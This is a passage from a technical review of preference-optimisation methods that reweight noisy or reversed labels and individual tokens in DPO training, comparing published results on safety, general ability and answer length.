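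Luo and colleagues' simulations fit this pattern. When they reversed labels only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95 per cent of the reversed pairs and 0.8 per cent of the correct ones. When the minimum margin was 1.5, it flagged 70 per cent of the reversed pairs.

When the reversed labels were spread at random, weighting each pair individually helped little more than using one reliability weight for all pairs. The relative error in the estimated parameters was 0.632 for DPO, 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.385 for the single-weight method. Nearly all the improvement over DPO came from estimating the size of preferences more accurately, because random mistakes shrink the margins without changing which response should rank higher.

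Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If some annotators find "As I told you yesterday" friendly and regularly choose it, their labels make the model more likely to use the phrase. RW-DPO's consistency proof requires the initial DPO model to point roughly in the right direction, and Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a minority of systematically reversed labels breaks this condition and the method stays near the wrong answer. The proof also covers only a linear model, not the settings used for the language model.

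### Fine-tuning with 10 to 30 per cent of labels reversed

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels reversed at random. They compared RW-DPO with its closest rival, PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which uses each pair's margin to estimate how far to treat the pair as correct, reversed or tied, and mixes three losses accordingly. The table shows percentage win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, after two epochs and averaged over three runs, where 50 means equal quality.

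| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, true rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, true rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed no worse as the number of wrong labels grew, but probably not because they found those labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 per cent of the reversed pairs, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. When 30 per cent of pairs were reversed, half of the pairs it flagged were correctly labelled, and more than two-thirds of the reversed pairs kept their full weight.

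PLC-DPO's corrections were no more likely to fall on reversed pairs than if it had chosen pairs at random. When 10, 20 and 30 per cent of pairs were reversed, the same percentages of its corrections fell on reversed pairs. Luo and colleagues had to calculate this from the finished model, so the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training. Even so, PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO, and both beat DPO when there were no reversed labels.

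The models trained with RW-DPO were also worse at recognising the better response in unseen pairs. At a reversal rate of 30 per cent, they chose correctly in 61.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 65.3 per cent for DPO and 66.9 per cent for conservative DPO. Giving contradicted pairs less weight may therefore improve a model's writing for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. One possible reason is answer length, because the judge was a reward model and such models tend to favour long answers. Assigning RW-DPO's weights to randomly chosen pairs would show how much the choice of pairs matters.

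Training time also matters, because the weights depend on margins that take time to form. After one epoch, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent was 48.8 with the original labels and 31.6 with 30 per cent of them reversed. DPO's win rate was lower in both cases, at 37.8 and 26.4.

### Learning the weights from a second loss

RW-DPO uses a fixed formula to turn margins into weights. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) instead train a small network to set the weights. The network takes a pair's margin and the sum of its two log-ratios and outputs a loss weight between 0 and 1, so it can remove the pair's influence on training but cannot reverse its preference label.

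The optimisation has two levels. The inner level trains the language model on the noisy pairs with the current weights, and the outer level adjusts the weighting network to lower a second loss. A full update works as follows:

1. The program weights a batch of noisy pairs and takes a trial step with the language model.
2. It measures the second loss after the trial step, and finds the direction in which the model's parameters would raise that loss fastest.
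3. It moves the original parameters slightly in that direction and then slightly in the opposite one, and records how each noisy pair's DPO loss changes.
4. If a pair's loss rises and falls together with the second loss, training on the pair helps, and the network learns to give such pairs more weight. If they move in opposite directions, it learns to give them less.
5. The language model takes its real step with the revised weights.

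The second loss would ideally use pairs with verified labels. Qu and colleagues instead translate prompts from the noisy training set into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged. If the model gives its preference on the original prompt a probability of at least 60 per cent, that preference becomes a provisional label. The second loss then measures whether the model has the same preference on the reworded prompt, without using the annotators' labels.

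Ideal weights would let DPO learn the same margin from partly reversed labels as from clean data. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer response A to B, and 20 per cent of the labels are reversed. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. The true odds are 9 to 1, but the observed odds are only 2.8 to 1. Giving labels for A about 3.2 times the weight of labels for B restores the true odds. The general theorem is that the ratio of the weights must equal the true odds divided by the observed odds.

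Qu and colleagues proved that the two-level optimisation finds this ratio if the second loss uses clean preferences and the model can fit every pair independently. The method used in practice meets neither condition. A typical pair also has only one label, so there is no opposing label to balance it against.

The method needs more computation than DPO because each update of the weighting network requires a trial step, a gradient on the reworded prompts and two extra evaluations of the training batch. Step 3 avoids storing the second-order calculation that an exact method would need, and Qu and colleagues also reduced the computation by updating the network only once every ten training steps. They trained Llama-2-7B on four 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

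GPT-5.1 compared the resulting answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts per task. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means equal quality. Each cell gives the scores with 20, 30 and 40 per cent of labels reversed.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.78, 0.76, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.91 |
| rDPO | 1.33, 1.41, 1.41 | 1.25, 1.33, 1.22 |
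| Dr. DPO | 1.44, 1.52, 1.37 | 1.40, 1.44, 1.24 |
| Fixed weight, σ(m) | 1.44, 1.53, 1.37 | 1.45, 1.49, 1.20 |
| Learned weights, verified labels | 1.41, 1.52, 1.53 | 1.41, 1.59, 1.23 |
| Learned weights, reworded prompts | 1.48, 1.53, 1.50 | 1.45, 1.61, 1.24 |

The fixed weight brought most of the benefit. It scored almost the same as Dr. DPO on summaries, as expected, because both methods weight pairs in nearly the same way. Learning the weights clearly helped in two of the six settings, summaries at 40 per cent and dialogue at 30 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

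The learned weights separated reversed pairs from correct ones when fewer pairs were reversed. On summaries with 20 per cent reversed, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40 per cent reversed, the averages were almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.50.

The reworded prompts did as well as verified labels overall, but only 256 or 512 verified pairs were available. Consistency also doesn't show that a label is correct, because a model that has learnt to favour "As I told you yesterday" will probably do so under both wordings of the question, and the second loss will reward that agreement. Even a model trained on the original labels gave the right provisional label for only 83 per cent of the summary pairs and 76 per cent of the dialogue pairs that passed the 60 per cent threshold.

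### Partly reversing a few pairs in safety data

A reversed safety pair teaches the model to give the more harmful answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, limit how much correction a method can make in each batch. Once the first 30 per cent of training is over, their method picks out the pairs with the most negative margins and replaces each one's loss with

(1 − w)ℓ(m) + wℓ(−m)

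The average w across a batch can't exceed 0.3. In a batch of ten with margins of −3 and −2.5 and eight positive margins, the published formula sets w to 1 for the worst pair and 0.75 for the other negative pair. That second pair still pushes the model towards its given label, but with a strength of 0.17 instead of 0.92. In practice, the mixing mostly cancels harmful pushes on the model and rarely pushes it strongly in the opposite direction.

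When every margin is positive, the formula spreads the whole allowance evenly and gives each pair a w of 0.3, which amounts to conservative DPO. But Liu and colleagues write that most pairs keep a w of zero, so their software presumably handles this case separately.

CompassDPO also partly caps losses above the batch's 70th percentile throughout training. The table shows attack success for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, as measured by one of two safety judges. Lower values are better.

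| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO was the safest method at every reversal rate. It led DPO by 47 points when 30 per cent of pairs were reversed, but it already led by 44 points when none were. This may be because the original data contain many wrong labels, or the method may help for another reason. When Liu and colleagues tested each technique alone, capping high losses improved results more than partial reversal did, which also suggests that correcting labels was not the main benefit.

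Some of the added safety came with more needless refusals. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, CompassDPO refused harmless but difficult requests more often than DPO, though less often than Dr. DPO. CompassDPO barely increased training time.

### When the contradicted pair is right

All these methods reduce the influence of pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label, whereas weighting by difficulty increases it. The margin alone can't determine which approach is appropriate, because a reversed label and a badly needed correction both produce a negative margin. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to suppress a particular behaviour.

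A pair becomes suspect only if training has moved the model towards the rejected response. Every margin starts at zero, even if the model already strongly favours that response, so a habit the model starts with does not make a pair suspect on its own.

A method that gives less weight to pairs that conflict with the majority can easily weaken a rare correction. Suppose 19,600 pairs reward a warm, familiar tone and 400 reject invented memories of earlier conversations. Learning the familiar tone may also make the model more likely to say "As I told you yesterday". The 400 corrections then have negative margins, and the method will reduce the weight of the only pairs that train against the phrase.

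One response is to wait before correcting any labels. RW-DPO uses ordinary DPO for the first 7 per cent of its updates, PLC-DPO also has a warm-up, and CompassDPO delays its partial reversals. Liu and colleagues found that CompassDPO without this delay could perform worse than DPO, because early margins are unstable. But waiting mainly protects against random fluctuations. It also gives the familiar tone more time to spread, so it does little for the 400 corrections.

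Another approach is to correct labels cautiously. Cho and colleagues apply their correction only to the extent that one of the three explanations for a pair clearly dominates, CompassDPO limits its corrections in each batch, and Luo and colleagues chose settings that prevent full reversal. This limits the damage when a correctly labelled pair is flagged by mistake, although a pair with a reliability weight only slightly above one half still has very little influence.

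Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the objection. They compared their partial cap with a version that removed the high-loss pairs from each batch. Removing them made the model slightly safer, but it lowered scores for general knowledge and conversation and increased needless refusals. Some of the high-loss pairs were evidently useful for training.

False alarms are also common. When 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, RW-DPO flagged 13 per cent of all pairs, and about three-quarters of those flags were correct. These averages don't show whether the false alarms are spread randomly or concentrated in a few hundred corrections of one behaviour. Developers could find out by checking the labels of all pairs about that behaviour by hand, recording their weights, and measuring how often the finished model still produces the unwanted output.

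Developers can more safely use the weights to decide which labels to check again. With 20 per cent of the labels reversed, RW-DPO flagged about 3,000 of the 19,852 pairs, and about 1,200 of those flagged were reversed. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 600 reversed pairs. A second annotator's opinion also adds information that cannot be calculated from the first label, and once a pair has passed the check, the developer can fix its reliability at 1.

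## Keeping general ability: weighting the tokens of rejected responses

Even a correct label applies to a whole response, but most of a rejected response may be worth keeping. Labelling the harmless passages, as in the X-ray experiment, requires a separate judgement on every line. Several research groups instead calculate a weight for each token from the probabilities, gradients or internal states of language models. Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, estimates how much training against a rejected token would weaken the chosen response, and reduces that token's penalty accordingly.

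### Comparing gradients

For each token in a rejected response, the program computes gₜ, the gradient of the token's log-probability. Moving the parameters along gₜ makes the token more likely. The program also computes g⁺, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability. Training against the token moves the parameters along −gₜ, and a small step of size ε changes the chosen response's log-probability by about −ε⟨gₜ, g⁺⟩. If the inner product is large and positive, penalising the token also makes the chosen response less likely.

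The program calculates this inner product twice, once with the chosen response from the same pair and once with the average gradient of all the chosen responses in the data. The larger result is the token's score, and the weight follows from it:

sₜ = max(⟨gₜ, g⁺ from the same pair⟩, ⟨gₜ, average g⁺⟩)

wₜ = σ(−sₜ / M), where M is the largest absolute score in that rejected response

The loss multiplies the log-ratio of each token in the rejected response by wₜ and leaves the tokens in the chosen response at a weight of 1. The table uses made-up scores for the egg answer that begins "As I told you yesterday".

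| Rejected token | Score | Score divided by M | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minutes" | 3 | 1 | 0.27 |
| "it" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "yesterday" | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

Dividing by M keeps the input between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Each rejected token therefore keeps only part of its penalty from ordinary DPO. The average weight was 0.489, which roughly halves the push on the rejected side, much as scaling down that whole side would.

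The division also makes the weights relative within each response. A response that is wrong throughout gets weights from the same range as one with a single error, and one extreme score moves all the other weights in that response towards 0.5.

In the published examples, the weights depend on context. One prompt asked for data with no surrounding text, but the rejected answer put the data in a code block. The block's opening marker got a high weight and its closing marker a low one. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Concentrating the weight on the start of an error is efficient, but once the model has begun an unwanted passage, it may still be likely to continue it.

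Using the average gradient could also protect an unwanted phrase if many chosen responses still contain it, as GPT-4's edited X-ray reports did. The average gradient may then favour the phrase and lower its weight.

Computing these gradients for all seven billion parameters would take too much computation, so the program computes them only for a small added set of about 160 million. It obtains the inner products for all the tokens in a response in a single pass, without storing each token's gradient. Calculating the weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, and one training run took 40. A single run, including the weight calculation, therefore takes about two and a half times as much GPU time as ordinary DPO. Reusing the weights for ten runs reduces the extra time to 16 per cent.

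### Results on 11 benchmarks

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3, an open model, for one epoch with a beta of 0.1. They averaged the scores over three runs.

| Test | Before DPO | DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 44.4 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 20.3 | 21.4 | 24.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 68.8 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
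| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Mathematics (Omega 500) | 11.5 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.99 |

GAW-PO beat ordinary DPO on eight tests and did worse on GPQA, AIME 2025 and Omega 500. On GPQA it also scored lower than the model had before preference training. Most of its average lead comes from BBH and LiveCodeBench, and on the other nine tests the lead averages only 0.3 points.

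GAW-PO also trained at a higher learning rate than DPO in this comparison (0.00001 versus 0.000002). When both used the higher rate in a sweep of beta, they performed similarly at the larger betas, including 0.1. Much of the 0.97-point lead may therefore come from the learning rate.

The sweep gives stronger evidence for the method, because GAW-PO did best at a beta of 0.002, where DPO collapsed. At that beta, D has to reach about 1,500 before the built-in weight falls to 0.05. Training therefore pushes on both responses with almost constant strength, much as in the unweighted version of DPO that made a model repeat the word "when".

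Roughly halving the weight on rejected tokens helps in this situation because it penalises likelihood displacement. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and both fall by 10, the ordinary DPO loss stays the same because it depends on r⁺ − r⁻. With a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the loss depends on r⁺ − 0.489r⁻, which falls by about 5, so the loss rises. When r⁺ falls by 10, r⁻ must fall by more than 20 for the loss to improve.

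The updates to opening words that both responses share no longer cancel either. The chosen response raises each word's probability with a weight of 1, and the rejected response lowers it with a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the net effect is to raise it. This resembles adding some supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and it would happen even if every rejected token had the same weight in that range.

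### Random and uniform weights

Dutulescu and colleagues also trained a control that drew each rejected token's weight at random between 0 and 1, which gives nearly the same average weight as the control with a uniform weight of 0.489. All three runs in the table used a beta of 0.002.

| Test | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
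| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 30.0 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Most of the recovery from DPO's collapse came from the weaker penalty, and choosing which tokens to spare added 2.1 points.

Without HumanEval+, GAW-PO's 2.1-point lead over uniform weights falls to 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ score was also sensitive to a small change in the method. It fell to 63.0 when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single average gradient with separate averages for two groups of chosen responses, but was about 75.6 with four or eight groups. The weights seem to protect coding and reasoning, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. They made no clear difference in mathematics.

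The random weights also varied more widely than GAW-PO's, which may have put that control at a disadvantage. Shuffling the calculated weights among the tokens of each response would avoid this, because only their positions would change. The experiment also did not include other uniform weights, such as 0.25 or 0.75, and a tuned value might close some of the gap without extra computation.

None of the 11 tests measures an unwanted behaviour. At a given beta, GAW-PO applies at most 73 per cent of the usual weight to a faulty token, so it could preserve general ability but suppress the fault less.

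### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate each token's value by comparing two models, one that favours good responses (π₊) and one that favours bad ones (π₋). The estimate is

vₜ = log(π₊ / π₋), limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5

A token's weight is exp(vₜ) in a chosen response and exp(−vₜ) in a rejected one. A token that is three times as likely under the good model therefore has a weight of 3 in a chosen response and one third in a rejected one. Because the limits on vₜ are not symmetric around zero, weights range from 0.61 to 4.5 in chosen responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

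The best version uses two extra DPO runs to make the contrasting models, one with the original labels and one with the labels swapped. When Llama-2-7B was trained this way on PKU-SafeRLHF, 96.7 per cent of its responses were safe, compared with 74.4 per cent for ordinary DPO. Helpfulness barely changed, at 8.0 against 7.9 on a reward model's scale, and the MT-Bench score rose from 4.1 to 4.3. Another version takes less compute because it prompts one model to act as a harmless or a harmful assistant, but only 75.9 per cent of the responses were safe.

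Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9 per cent, and random weights gave 21 per cent. Liu and colleagues say the random weights lay between −0.5 and 1.5. If so, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction on those tokens, which could explain the low score. Neither control kept the average weights that TIS-DPO gave to chosen and rejected responses, so the results do not separate the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of the stronger push on chosen responses.

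A later comparison found much smaller gains. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic-HH, another safety dataset, 63.3 per cent of responses were safe with ordinary DPO and 92.6 per cent with TIS-DPO. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the same training dataset, sources of test prompts and safety judge, and reported 95.5 per cent for DPO and 96.7 per cent for TIS-DPO. Different starting models may explain the gap between the two DPO results, but much of the original improvement seems to depend on a weak baseline.

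### Weights from matching tokens

Ambiguity awareness optimisation (AAO), the method that Li and colleagues propose, reduces the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. It compares input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model takes account of context. If S is a token's highest similarity to any token in the other response, on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight is

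- (1 − S)², if S is above an upper threshold
- 1, if S lies between the two thresholds
- 1 + S, if S is below the lower threshold

A small network learns the thresholds during training. An exact match has a weight of zero. Below the lower threshold, the weight rises with similarity, so the most distinctive tokens get less extra weight than moderately distinctive ones. The published formula for S appears to contain a mistake, because it rescales the similarities separately for each token, which would give every token an S of 1. The paper's description of the formula suggests using one scale for all the comparisons in a pair.

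Matching tokens without considering their context can remove the error from the training signal. If the chosen answer is "Canberra, not Sydney" and the rejected one is "Sydney, not Canberra", every token has an exact match, so the pair has no effect on training. GAW-PO could distinguish the two uses of "Sydney" because their gradients depend on the preceding words.

AAO adds only 0.4 per cent to training time. For a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, AAO raised the share of harmless responses from 83.1 per cent with ordinary DPO to 91.3 per cent, while random weights gave 83.4 per cent. The Arena-Hard score for instruction following rose from 26.0 to 41.0. But the safety and instruction-following results come from separate models trained on different data, so they don't show whether one model can improve on both.

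The extra loss that trains the thresholds also includes a term that raises the probability of chosen responses. That term could produce some of the improvement by itself if its gradient reaches the language model. When Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO with fixed thresholds, it averaged 40.52 on their benchmarks, slightly below ordinary DPO.

### Weights from optimal transport

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, do the opposite, giving more weight to tokens with a close counterpart in the other response. They argue that content shared by both responses is more likely to address the question. Their method, OTPO, represents each token by its last-layer hidden embedding, which does reflect context.

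Optimal transport finds how to move a quantity from one set of points to another with the least total distance, weighted by the amount moved. Here the points are the tokens of the two responses, and the distance is measured between their embeddings. More weight moves to or from a token that has a near neighbour in the other response, and the total moved becomes that token's weight. OTPO then rescales the weights on each side to add up to the number of tokens in the shorter response, which removes the advantage that ordinary DPO gives to longer responses.

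With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.1 per cent for DPO and 53.4 per cent for OTPO. A control with the same total weights as OTPO, but spread equally within each response, scored 52.6 per cent. Equalising the totals therefore accounted for about 85 per cent of the gain, and the transport calculation added less than one percentage point.

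OTPO's answers were 17 per cent shorter than DPO's, but general ability fell further. The average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning was 66.7 before training, 65.7 after DPO and 63.9 after OTPO. SamPO, which equalises the totals by dropping random tokens from the longer response, had the same average as OTPO. The loss therefore probably comes from equalising the totals rather than from favouring shared tokens. With a different dataset, HelpSteer2, OTPO caused no such loss, but its answers were slightly longer than DPO's.

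### Weights for unreliable labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Their method pairs the first chosen token with the first rejected one, the second with the second, and so on. It ranks every token's probability within the training batch on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives both tokens at a position the weight

w = 1.5 exp[−0.3(rejected rank − chosen rank)]

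The method lowers the weight when the rejected token is much more likely than the chosen one, on the assumption that the label is wrong. But a bad habit produces the same pattern, so if the egg assistant usually starts with "As", the correction "Boil" gets a reduced weight from the first training step. Methods based on the margin avoid this problem at the start of training because every margin is then zero.

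The reduction is modest, since all the weights lie between 1.1 and 2.0. PORT therefore strengthens every token's contribution, and a uniform weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising beta from 0.1 to 0.15. The tuning results suggest that this overall increase matters more than the differences between tokens. The validation measure was the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Changing the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled this gap in most cases, while changing the 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 altered it much less. However, larger weights tend to widen the gap anyway, and Zhu and colleagues did not test a uniform weight of 1.5.

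With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, 42 per cent of DPO's responses were safe, compared with 53 per cent for the best competing method and 55 per cent for PORT. The test had only 100 prompts, so PORT's lead over the best competing method is two responses.

A response can also count as safe without being useful. In one published example, someone asks how to take their sister for a walk by a river and push her in. PORT's answer ignores the request and rambles about Mother's Day, a winery and ice cream. The classifier marked it harmless, although the model neither refused nor responded sensibly.

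### Which experiments measured both suppression and ability

| Method | Unwanted output measured | Other abilities measured | Same trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | None | 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge | – |
| TIS-DPO | Unsafe responses | Helpfulness and conversation | Yes |
| AAO | Unsafe responses | Instruction following | No |
| OTPO | Excess length | Five tests of knowledge and reasoning | Yes |
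| PORT | Unsafe responses | Preference for its answers to the same safety prompts | Yes |

TIS-DPO provides the clearest evidence that an unwanted behaviour can be suppressed without making ordinary answers worse, but its experiments did not measure knowledge or needless refusals. OTPO was tested on length and general ability, and general ability fell in the one setting where OTPO clearly shortened answers. A direct test of GAW-PO would be to train a model with it on the X-ray pairs and count the invented comparisons, using a uniform weight of 0.489 as the control.
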